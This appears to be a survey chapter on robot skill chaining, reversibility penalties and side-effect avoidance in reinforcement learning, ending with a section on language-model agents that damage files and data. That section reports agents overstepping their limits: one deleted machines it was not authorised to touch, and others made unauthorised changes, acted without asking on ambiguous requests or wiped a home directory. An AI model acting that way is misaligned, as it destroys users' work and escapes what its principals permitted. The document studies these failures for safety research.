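STAP needs a model of how each skill changes the world. *SkillWeave* (Tamura, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids needing one by comparing possible endings with recorded examples of how the next subtask began. Its skills are diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a short series of movements called an action chunk. Different noise gives different chunks, so one skill can produce several continuations from the same state.

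People recorded 100 demonstrations of each subtask separately. They used remote control for reaching and carrying, and moved the robot's fingers by hand for delicate work. The first few states of each demonstration serve as examples of good starting states. As a skill nears completion, the robot repeats the following steps:

1. It samples several action chunks from the current skill.
2. It predicts the robot's configuration at the end of each chunk.
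3. It measures the average distance from that configuration to the nearest few starting states of the next skill.
4. It executes the chunk with the smallest distance.

The next skill takes over once the distance falls below a threshold. A limit on the number of steps keeps the robot from searching forever when it can't get close enough.

Tamura and colleagues tested this on a real arm with a 16-joint hand. Each task had two or three subtasks, and they ran 20 trials of each system per task.

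| Task | Without choosing among endings | With choosing among endings |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cube and rotate it in the hand | 10% | 45% |
| Unscrew a nut and put it in a container | 0% | 15% |
| Hold a kettle under a tap, open its lid and put it down | 5% | 20% |

The samples are small, but the overall difference is large, at 16 successes in 60 trials compared with 3. If hand-offs caused no failures, the skills' separate success rates would multiply to an average of 30%. The robot reached 27%, so most of its remaining failures came from the skills themselves. For example, placing the nut in the container succeeded only 30% of the time when tested alone.

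Three other systems, each trained with only one kind of demonstration, did not choose among endings either, and they never completed a task. They are weak baselines for judging hand-offs because their separate skills were so unreliable that even perfect hand-offs would have given average success rates of about 3% or less.

The distance covers the positions of the wrist, arm and fingers, but not the objects. The robot can therefore return its hand to a familiar pose without detecting that the cube has slipped. Displaced objects also caused some of the failed hand-offs in Zhang, Xiang and Chen's tests. Like T-STAR's discriminator, the distance measures only resemblance to earlier starting states, not the chance that later subtasks will succeed.

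### When the agent also chooses its subgoals

In the tasks so far, a person or another program fixed the order of subtasks. A task written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what should happen over time, may leave part of the order open. It can require the robot to eventually reach a blue region, or to stay out of green regions until it has reached a blue one. The agent then has to choose its next subgoal and how to reach it, and the subgoal it can reach fastest may be the wrong choice.

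Xu and Fekri give an example in which a robot has to visit a red ball and then a blue one. The blue ball is behind a locked door, and the key is in the room where the robot starts. If the robot uses a skill trained only to reach the red ball, it goes straight there and later has to come back for the key. In another example, a robot can complete its task by going to area *a*, for a reward of 1, or by going to *b* and then *c*, for a reward of 10. Area *a* is easier to reach, but entering it finishes the task and makes the larger reward unavailable.

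The implicit planner predicts how completing each remaining subtask would change the state, which gives a tree of possible futures. A neural network passes information from the ends of the tree back to the present, and the planner uses the result to choose the next subtask and estimate future reward. The policy that controls the robot trains with this estimate and takes later subtasks into account, so its skills differ from ordinary skills trained alone. But neither the planner nor the policy needs further training for a new logical task.

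Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, take nearly the opposite approach. Their method, GenZ-LTL, translates the logical task into a diagram of stages. At each stage, it lists the subgoals that would make progress and the conditions that would ruin the task. A single policy has practised reaching one random subgoal at a time while avoiding others. The agent picks the subgoal with the highest value of

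$$V_r - \lambda V_h$$

where $V_r$ estimates the reward for reaching it, $V_h$ estimates the worst violation along the way, and $\lambda$ sets how much violations count. It ignores whatever comes after that subgoal.

In a simulated arena with coloured regions, this short-sighted method completed 99% of runs on four simpler tasks and 98% on four more complex ones. DeepLTL, whose policy receives the whole sequence of coming subgoals, completed 91% and 87%. Guo and colleagues explain that DeepLTL trains only on sequences up to a certain length, so longer ones fall outside its training data. Their own policy avoids this problem because it never receives a sequence.

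However, the robot in this arena can drive from almost any region to any other, so a poor exit state usually means only a detour. On the simpler tasks, DeepLTL's successful runs took 220 steps on average and GenZ-LTL's took 255, which suggests that planning ahead saved some driving. The results therefore don't show that a robot can ignore later subtasks when it has to grasp a hook or leave a bend at speed.

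The exception is a broken rule, which no transition policy could repair. If the task forbids entering a green region before reaching a blue one and the robot does so, it can still drive anywhere, but nothing it does later can make the run satisfy the task. Guo and colleagues therefore treat such rules as hard limits during training instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward.

GenZ-LTL also switches to another subgoal when one takes too long. In one test, the robot had to reach either a place that was both blue and green or a magenta region. The blue and green regions were closer but didn't overlap, so the first option was impossible. The other methods got stuck on it, while GenZ-LTL could switch to magenta. But if an earlier choice has made every remaining subgoal unreachable, GenZ-LTL reports failure, even though a different choice might have completed the task.

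### Choosing a door by its predicted success

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, choose between exits using a map of which rooms connect. The agent has a trained policy for leaving a room in each direction while avoiding moving opponents. A planner calculates the route with the highest predicted value, so it can avoid a short route through a room where the agent often fails.

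The planner has to track which door the agent entered through. An agent that enters from the left may be able to leave safely through the top door, while one that enters from below would run into an opponent on the way, so each combination of entrance and exit has its own predicted value. The method lets the agent choose a better door but not a better way of going through it, because it assumes that the agent's starting state in the next room depends only on the door.

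Delgrange and colleagues trained four policies, one for each direction, and reused them in every room. In the video game Doom, the agent reached its goal in 89% of runs with 8 opponents, 78% with 14 and 39% with 20. In a grid world, it succeeded in 55 to 70% of runs with 9 rooms, 49 to 57% with 25 rooms and less than 3% with 49 rooms.

The formal guarantee limits how far the planner's predictions can be from the true values, based on the error of a simplified model that the system learns for the rooms. The measured limits on this error ranged from 0.32 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in the tests, the theorem multiplies the error by at least 100, so even the lowest measured limit gives a bound of at least 32. The predicted and true values both lie between 0 and 1, so this bound doesn't restrict the predictions at all.

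In Doom, the predictions were still accurate. With 8 opponents, the predicted value was 0.242 and the measured value was 0.234. Predictions could be badly wrong in the grid world, where one version with nine rooms had a predicted value of 0.434 but a measured value of 0.010. Ivanov and colleagues' verified regions for the racing car gave a much stronger guarantee but required a full model of the car's motion.

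### Why new orders need no retraining

The methods in this section let a skill end in several ways, whereas ROSAC and the methods for fixed sequences train each skill to end in one. Each later subtask has its own success estimate or recorded starting states, which describe what it needs, so a new order only changes which of these the robot uses. With ten skills, STAP needs ten success estimates and ten models, which it can combine for any of the 10,000 possible four-step sequences, including those that repeat skills.

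This works only if the estimates are accurate in the states that new orders produce. Agia and colleagues say that the skills must train at least partly on states likely to occur in the tasks, and a later account of STAP in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) repeats this condition. Delgrange and colleagues' guarantee likewise assumes that training covers the states the agent will reach in the full map. AROSAC's pool of exit states would be one way to provide such training states.

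*Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a run-time system can improve a fixed policy's performance on longer sequences and varied orders. A vision-language-action model succeeded in 85% of single subtasks, but when given one instruction covering 6 to 18 subtasks, it completed an average of only 0.93 in a row. The same model averaged 3.60 in a row when another system gave it one subtask at a time and decided when to move on. This system doesn't compare exit states, so the gain came from following the instruction and timing the hand-offs better.

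### Where choosing fails

The robot can only choose among endings its skills can produce, and the choice narrows the more a skill has learned to end in one particular way. If 10% of a skill's action chunks lead to a good exit state, a batch of 16 independent samples has an 81% chance of containing at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is 15%. STAP samples candidates near each policy's suggestion, so it can also miss a good grip that is very different from the usual one.

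Searching through many candidates also tends to select plans whose scores are too high. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.16 too high on average. Errors are usually larger in states unlike those the skills have practised in, so the planner may prefer a plan because it passes through such states.

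As a remedy, Agia and colleagues tried discarding the plans with the most uncertain estimates. This greatly improved the success rate on a packing task in which some objects lay tipped over, stacked or behind the robot, positions that the skills' training had not included. On another task, where the planner succeeded 97% of the time without this filter, filtering lowered the rate slightly. Calculating the uncertainty also slowed planning.

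Planning takes considerable computation. Agia and colleagues allowed 1,000 candidates for each adjustable number, so a ten-skill plan with 40 numbers could involve 40,000 candidates. The delay is acceptable for a robot arm but not for a racing car at full speed. STAP is also less useful when the robot can't observe much of its surroundings or when other agents move unpredictably, because its models can't predict later states well.

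All the methods that choose an exit state to suit the next subtask also need to know what that subtask is before the current one ends. A car that identifies a segment only on entering it can't adjust how it leaves the previous bend, so it would still need skills that prepare for any turn.

### Human inputs and tests

| Method | What people supplied | What the tests varied |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (transition policies) | Trained skills, success tests | Simulated walking and robot-arm tasks |
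| Xu and colleagues | Pretrained robot policy, basic movement commands, up to 20 practice runs per task | Ten new layouts per task; two tasks on a real arm |
| Agia and colleagues | Four adjustable movements, success tests, object positions, order of skills or a program to plan it | New sequences of 4 to 10 skills in simulation |
| Tamura and colleagues | 100 demonstrations per subtask, boundaries, stopping threshold | Object positions on a real robot, with one order per task |
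| Xu and Fekri | Logical description of the task, detectors for its conditions | New logical tasks in three environments |
| Guo and colleagues | Logical description of the task, detectors for its conditions | New tasks with up to 12 subgoals; size and number of regions |
| Delgrange and colleagues | Map, entrances and exits, starting states for training | More rooms and opponents |

Adding a fifth skill to STAP's library would require a programmed movement, a success test and separate training for the new skill, its success estimate and its model. The four existing skills could stay as they are, unless the new one left objects in positions the existing skills had not been trained on.

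## Preserving options when future tasks are unknown

The methods described so far need some information about what comes next, such as a list of subtasks, a fixed order or the next instruction. But the owner of a household robot may not know today what they will ask it to do tomorrow. An engineer can still reward the robot for finishing today's job in a state that keeps many other jobs possible. The simplest way is to penalise the robot for doing anything it can't undo.

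### Learning which actions the agent can undo

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots that had to practise for long periods without anyone watching. They count a state as irreversible if the agent can't get back from it to its starting states without help, as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. Their method, PAINT, changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

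$$\tilde{r}(s, a) = \begin{cases} r(s, a) & \text{if } s' \text{ is reversible} \\ R_{\min} - \epsilon & \text{if } s' \text{ is irreversible} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward the environment can give and $\epsilon$ is a margin that the designer chooses. An agent that enters an irreversible state stays in irreversible states, so it receives the penalty $R_{\min} - \epsilon$ at every later step. The discounted total is $(R_{\min} - \epsilon)/(1 - \gamma)$, which the algorithm can compute directly instead of learning. With rewards between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, losing the object has a value of −10. This is worse than the 0 an agent gets for keeping the object on the table and achieving nothing.

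People have to tell the agent which states are irreversible, but they don't have to label every state. Once a run enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, so each run changes from reversible to irreversible at most once. A person can find the change by binary search, judging the middle state of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. About 15 labels are enough for a run of 25,000 steps. A classifier learns from these labels, and when it rates the current state as more likely irreversible than not, the agent asks for a reset. The person resets the scene and provides the labels in the same visit.

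In a maze with trenches that the agent could fall into but not leave, PAINT needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. In two robot-arm tasks, it needed 80 resets for placing a mug and 124 for inserting a peg, or at most about one every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. A simulated running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets.

In the maze, the classifier also marked most places off the route to the goal as irreversible, although the agent could have returned from many of them. Xie and colleagues point out that this helped by giving the agent less to explore. That was useful because the agent had only one goal. For a robot whose next job is unknown, the same error would rule out places it may later have to visit.

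### Learning reversibility without labels

An agent can also estimate reversibility from its own experience. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed training a network to judge which of two states usually comes first. If broken vases always come after whole ones, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. PAINT needed far fewer resets than this method in the robot-arm tasks, but it required the labels.

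Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, used a simpler estimate and combined it with an undo function. For each action $a$ in each state $s$, their algorithm keeps a running average $\Phi(s, a)$ of how often the agent was back in $s$ within $K$ steps. The reward becomes

$$r' = r - \lambda\,\bigl(1 - \Phi(s, a)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The algorithm also puts the agent back where it was whenever an action turns out much worse than expected. In their tests, "much worse" meant at least three times as bad as the current estimate. If the agent expected a total of −10 and the outcome pointed to −30 or lower, the algorithm undid the step.

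They tested this on two small standard problems. In one, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and loses 100 points each time it falls. In the other, a taxi loses 10 points whenever it tries to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place.

| | Plain Q-learning | Penalty only | Undo only | Both, with stronger corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff: average reward | −399.8 | −427.5 | −174.9 | −179.8 |
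| Cliff: falls per episode | 2.21 | 2.38 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Taxi: average reward | −1,652.9 | −1,686.1 | −551.8 | −567.1 |
| Taxi: illegal actions per episode | 110.2 | 111.8 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The undo function therefore produced the whole improvement, and the reversibility penalty alone made the agent slightly worse in both problems. Sorstkins and colleagues suggest that the penalty does not distinguish harmless movements from dangerous ones. The reversibility estimate is based on whether the agent did return to an earlier state, not whether it could have. An agent that drives straight to its goal never returns, so its best moves look irreversible.

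Even the success of the undo function is weak evidence that the agent learned to avoid bad states. The published averages are consistent only if undone steps carry no penalty. In the taxi problem, the full system undid 111.5 steps per episode, close to the ordinary learner's 110.2 illegal actions, so the agent probably kept trying bad moves about as often as before. The cliff route takes 13 steps, but both agents averaged more than 180, so neither had learned it well.

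Choosing the settings also required knowledge of each problem. Near the cliff, the agent did best when it started by assuming that almost nothing was reversible, but in the taxi problem it did best when it started by assuming that almost everything was. The undo function is easy to provide in a simulator, but a robot can't restore a broken vase.

### Eggs and kitchens

Penalising irreversible actions also fails when the job requires one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of making an omelette. Once the robot has broken an egg, it can't return to the starting state, so a reward for being able to return is the same whether or not it then sets the kitchen on fire. PAINT avoids this problem by assuming that the best policy never enters an irreversible state.

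Krakovna and colleagues start from the reason people mind such damage, which is that they may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. Their agent receives an extra reward for being able to complete a future task, chosen at random:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^{\star}(s), \qquad V_i^{\star}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

Future task $i$ is to reach a goal state, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to get there from $s$. A goal ten steps away has value $\gamma^{10}$, and one the agent can no longer reach has value 0. $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task is over and $1 - \gamma$ before that, as if the task had probability $1 - \gamma$ of ending at each step.

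At an exit state, the agent receives an extra reward equal to the continuation value averaged over unspecified future tasks. Each task is to reach a goal state, and Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely to be the next goal, $F(i) = 1/|\mathcal{S}|$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states in the environment. A reward for reversibility is the special case in which the only possible future task is to return to the starting state. The uniform distribution also includes that task, but in an environment with a million states it gives the task a probability of only one in a million.

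Suppose a kitchen contains ten objects, each either whole or destroyed, and the robot can destroy any of them but repair none. A goal state specifies the condition of all ten, which gives 1,024 possible goals. The robot can reach all of them at the start, 512 after it breaks one egg, and only 1 after a fire destroys everything. If travel time doesn't matter, breaking the egg cuts the future-task reward by half, and the fire cuts it by 99.9%. The robot therefore has a reason not to break a second egg if an omelette needs only one.

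Averaging over goals is essential here because a worst-case value like ROSAC's would be zero once the robot had broken a single egg, and the robot would then have no reason to prevent the fire.

### Interference

An agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible may try to stop people from using things up. If someone is eating dinner, any future task that involves the food will soon be impossible, so the agent can get more reward by taking the plate away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, which they define as departing from a default course of action for any purpose other than the current task.

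Their smallest example has two states. By default, the world moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and can't go back, but the agent can hold it at $x_0$. From $x_0$, both states remain possible goals. The agent gains from holding the world still whenever

$$F(0) > (1 - \gamma)\,F(1)$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, this is true if a future task at $x_0$ is more than 1% as likely as one at $x_1$. The agent therefore always interferes when the goals are equally likely.

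To prevent this, the designer specifies a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The algorithm works out the state $s'$ that the world would be in by now if the agent had followed the baseline policy from the start. It then imagines two agents setting off for the same future goal, one from the real state $s$ and the other from $s'$. The extra reward for that goal arrives only when both have reached it, so its value is

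$$V_i^{\star}(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right]$$

If the person would have eaten the food anyway, the imagined agent at $s'$ can't complete a task that needs it. That task's value is zero whether or not the real agent takes the plate, so the real agent gains nothing by interfering. If a vase would have stayed whole but the real agent has broken it, the agent can't reach goals that need a whole vase and loses their value. The real agent also earns nothing extra for making a goal easier to reach than it would have been by default.

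Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, this removes the incentive to interfere. The larger of the two step counts is always at least the baseline's count, so no policy can earn more extra reward than the baseline policy.

The proof doesn't cover environments with chance events. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over the vase 10% of the time. The agent should let this happen in those cases, but it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. To do this, it would have to know what the person would have done in that particular run. In a simulator, this can be found by replaying the same random numbers with and without the agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

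### Tests in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in four kinds of grid, in which the agent moves one square at a time towards a goal.

- In the sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. The agent can go straight to its goal or take a longer path and move the dish off the belt.
- In the vase grid, a vase stands on the shortest path.
- In the box grid, the shortest path pushes a box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer path pushes it sideways, so that the agent can still move it later. Neither path lets the agent return to the exact starting state.
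- In the coin grids, two or three boxes stand between the agent and the coins it has to collect. Pushing them against walls is quicker than walking round them. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the job itself is irreversible.

The table gives the average number of interfering acts or side effects per episode at the end of training.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
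|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward kept the agent from breaking the vase, since the agent could reach its goal without doing anything permanent. It made no difference in the box and coin grids. The future-task reward with a baseline prevented all side effects and interference wherever the agent could compute it exactly. Computing it exactly requires values for reaching every state from every other state, which was already too much to compute for three boxes and three coins.

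The neural network in the last two rows estimates the value of any goal from any state. It makes larger problems feasible, but with three coins the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, a third as many as with no extra reward. Real environments are far larger than any of these grids, so the network's results matter more than those from exact calculation.

These tests only count side effects. No agent went on to do a second task in the state it had left, which would have directly tested whether the reward preserves later options.

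### Comparing with doing nothing

Turner and colleagues introduced a closely related method, attainable utility preservation, in 2020. It gives the agent a set of other reward functions and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them. In simple problems, reward functions chosen at random were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues later used a single reward function, produced by a neural network that compresses images, which worked well in a more complex game called SafeLife.

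The baseline for the future-task reward is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start, whereas the baseline for attainable utility preservation is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the previous step onwards.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A step-by-step comparison can include this predicted damage and penalise the agent for opening the door. But the agent has to open the door to leave, so it incurs the penalty whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and shut the door. If the comparison is instead with never having opened the door, a broken vase still counts as damage, so the agent shuts the door.

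Comparing with the start can cause a different problem. Suppose an agent must rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. The vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the agent may collect its reward for lifting the vase off and then put it back. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is safe, instead of once for the rescue. The person who writes the reward must then specify which changes the job is meant to achieve.

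### Other people's future tasks

Both methods consider only what the agent itself could do later. A robot that can climb over a pile of boxes loses little by leaving them in a doorway, but its owner may no longer get through. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore reward the agent for the value that others can expect after it has finished. When it stops in a terminal state $s'$, it receives

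$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} \mathsf{P}(V)\, V(s')$$

where $r_1$ is its own reward, each $V$ is a guess at what the state is worth to someone who acts next, and $\mathsf{P}(V)$ is the probability of that guess. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's count. Without discounting, the basic future-task reward is a special case in which the agent that acts next is the same one.

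They also propose rewarding the agent for stopping in the initiation sets of the skills that the next people or robots have, if those skills are known, so that all of them remain usable. This is the same chaining condition, $T_{i-1} \subseteq I_i$, except that somebody else performs the later subtask.

The main test is a grid world in which agents gather wood and tools to make a box in a factory that has only one key. When two agents work at the same time, an agent that cares only about itself leaves with the key. It scores −24, and the other agent, which can't finish, scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the other's by 90, so the agent returns it if its caring coefficient is above 1/90. If the coefficient is above 1, the agent lets the other use the key first, which shifts 8 points from itself to the other and leaves the total at −58.

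How the agent combines other agents' interests also affects where it leaves things. In another grid, several agents want to play with a doll, one after another. If the agent is rewarded for the average outcome, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it is rewarded for the worst case, it puts the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If it is rewarded only for not making anyone worse off, it leaves the doll where it found it.

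High coefficients can lead an agent to spend many points on a favour. In a third example, an agent with a coefficient of 10 for a garden's owner spent 50 points on a fence, which forced someone else to take a longer route.

### What the designer still has to decide

None of these methods needs a list of later subtasks, but each relies on assumptions about the future, including which tasks will matter. Treating every state as an equally likely goal makes the penalty depend on how the designer describes the state. In the kitchen with ten objects, breaking a family heirloom and crushing a paper cup both halve the number of reachable goals. The agent receives no penalty for destroying an object that the description leaves out. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning each goal's probability from human feedback, which would bring back some of the human work that the method was meant to save.

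The method of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues requires even more information, since someone has to supply the values that other people attach to each state. They did not address how to obtain realistic values. Different people's rewards may also be on different scales, and the caring coefficients have to correct for this.

The designer must also choose a baseline policy. In a grid world, doing nothing means staying on the same square. For a racing car, it could mean braking, coasting or holding the wheel still, which lead to very different outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues take the baseline as given and leave the choice to later work.

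Finally, the designer has to set $\beta$. The agent ignores the future if it is too low, and may not finish its job if it is too high, because finishing uses something up. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 for each agent and kept the highest at which the agent still earned its full reward, or 90% of it with the neural network. This is much easier than setting several weights by judgement, but it takes repeated training and works only if the designer knows what the full reward is.

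Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also warn that if what follows the task is likely to have a negative value, the agent can avoid the penalty by never finishing. They prove that, without discounting, this can't happen if every step has a cost and some policy always finishes.

### Files, accounts and databases

Software agents built on language models face the same problem when they change files, send messages or delete records. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which a coding agent does what the user asked but also causes damage, such as deleting unrelated files. Such a run meets the completion condition but has a bad exit state.

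OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such a case. A user allowed the model GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

Many developers try to prevent this with written instructions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested one such instruction, which told agents to ask when a request was ambiguous, on 11 models and 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program checks every change the agent makes against that list.

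The tested models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. When the request was ambiguous, for example because two emails fitted the description, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. In about half of the runs with unauthorised changes, the effects reached someone outside the organisation, for example through an email that nobody can take back. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two completed similar shares of the tasks. Newer models have replaced most of those tested. The benchmark also measures whether agents had permission to act, and many unauthorised changes, such as a comment on a ticket, are easy to undo.

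User reports support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the model was a cause in 168 of them. In 38 cases, the model did not follow an explicit instruction. In one report, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's whole home directory, because "~" also stands for that directory.

The placement of a written reminder can matter as much as its wording. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built 60 small puzzles in which an agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can make the necessary change impossible. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-4o-mini read the wrong record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. A one-sentence reminder in the rules removed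 a third to a half of these mistakes for every model except GPT-4o-mini, which nothing helped. Attaching the same sentence to every record removed most of the other three models' mistakes.

The puzzles are artificial, but they show that a model can fail to work out which action closes off an option when it needs to, even if it is capable of doing so. They also show the limits of fixed lists of safe actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions by whether someone can undo them, and places reading a file among those that never need undoing, which is usually right but is wrong in Zhang's puzzles.

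Some models already treat permanent actions with more care. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents decided whether to act on incomplete information. In one version of the test, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible than when it was permanent.

### Training agents to leave things intact

Developers can also train caution into the model. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models, which write and edit code, were more likely to destroy data when a user had changed the same files while the model was working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes training against this with reinforcement learning, in which a simulated user made conflicting edits and the model earned a reward if it didn't revert them. On a test of preserving users' changes and avoiding destructive actions, the new model scored 0.75, compared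 with 0.70 and 0.66 for its two predecessors. The gain is modest, and other differences between the models may account for some of it.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company used the same training for a later model and added written instructions for it to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. People chose which failure the model learned to avoid. They had to see it, build a simulated user that provoked it and write a reward that discouraged it. Ivanov and colleagues arrived at their racing car's off-centre penalty in much the same way.

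OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the clearest comparison between training and written rules. OpenAI tested agents in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and confusing permissions, and gave each task a safe solution. It ran every model with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when to stop and ask for approval.

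| Share of runs with | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The written policy prevented the older model from taking any destructive actions in the test and stopped most unauthorised transactions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions, did slightly better without the policy than the older model did with it, and adding the policy improved its results little. So written rules can work well in some settings, despite the failures in the office tasks and the user reports.

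The table can't show how much of the improvement came from training in caution, because GPT-6 Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in many other ways. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in a test doesn't prove a model is reliable elsewhere. In simulations of OpenAI engineers' work, GPT-6 Astra still sometimes gave automated programs broader permissions than they needed.

Training doesn't always make agents cautious in new situations. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small models partly on examples of tool calls they should not make. Adding these examples brought no improvement over ordinary training on good examples, and when a request could refer to more than one contact, no version of the model learned to ask which one the user meant.

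### Human inputs and tests

| Method | What people supplied | What the tests varied |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | About 1,000 to 9,000 reversibility labels, resets on request, penalty margin, demonstrations for some tasks | Four simulated environments, each with its own training |
| Sorstkins and colleagues | Undo function, settings for each problem | Two small standard problems, each with its own training |
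| Krakovna and colleagues | Set of future goals, baseline policy, rule for choosing $\beta$ | Five small grids, each with its own training |
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | Values for those who act next, caring coefficients | Small grids, with another agent carrying out its own task in some |
| OpenAI, simulated user | A reward for keeping the user's edits, a simulated user who makes them | Coding tasks with conflicting edits |
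| OpenAI, caution and written policy | Training examples, a text on when to ask for approval | Several kinds of office software and of harm |

Krakovna and colleagues' method needs no new reward for a new kind of later subtask, as long as the description of the state includes whatever the subtask depends on. For the racing car, the method would treat every combination of position, speed and heading as a possible goal, though no track would require most of them. The trained software agents work in far larger environments, but if they start to cause a kind of damage that their training didn't cover, someone has to notice it and write a rule or reward against it.
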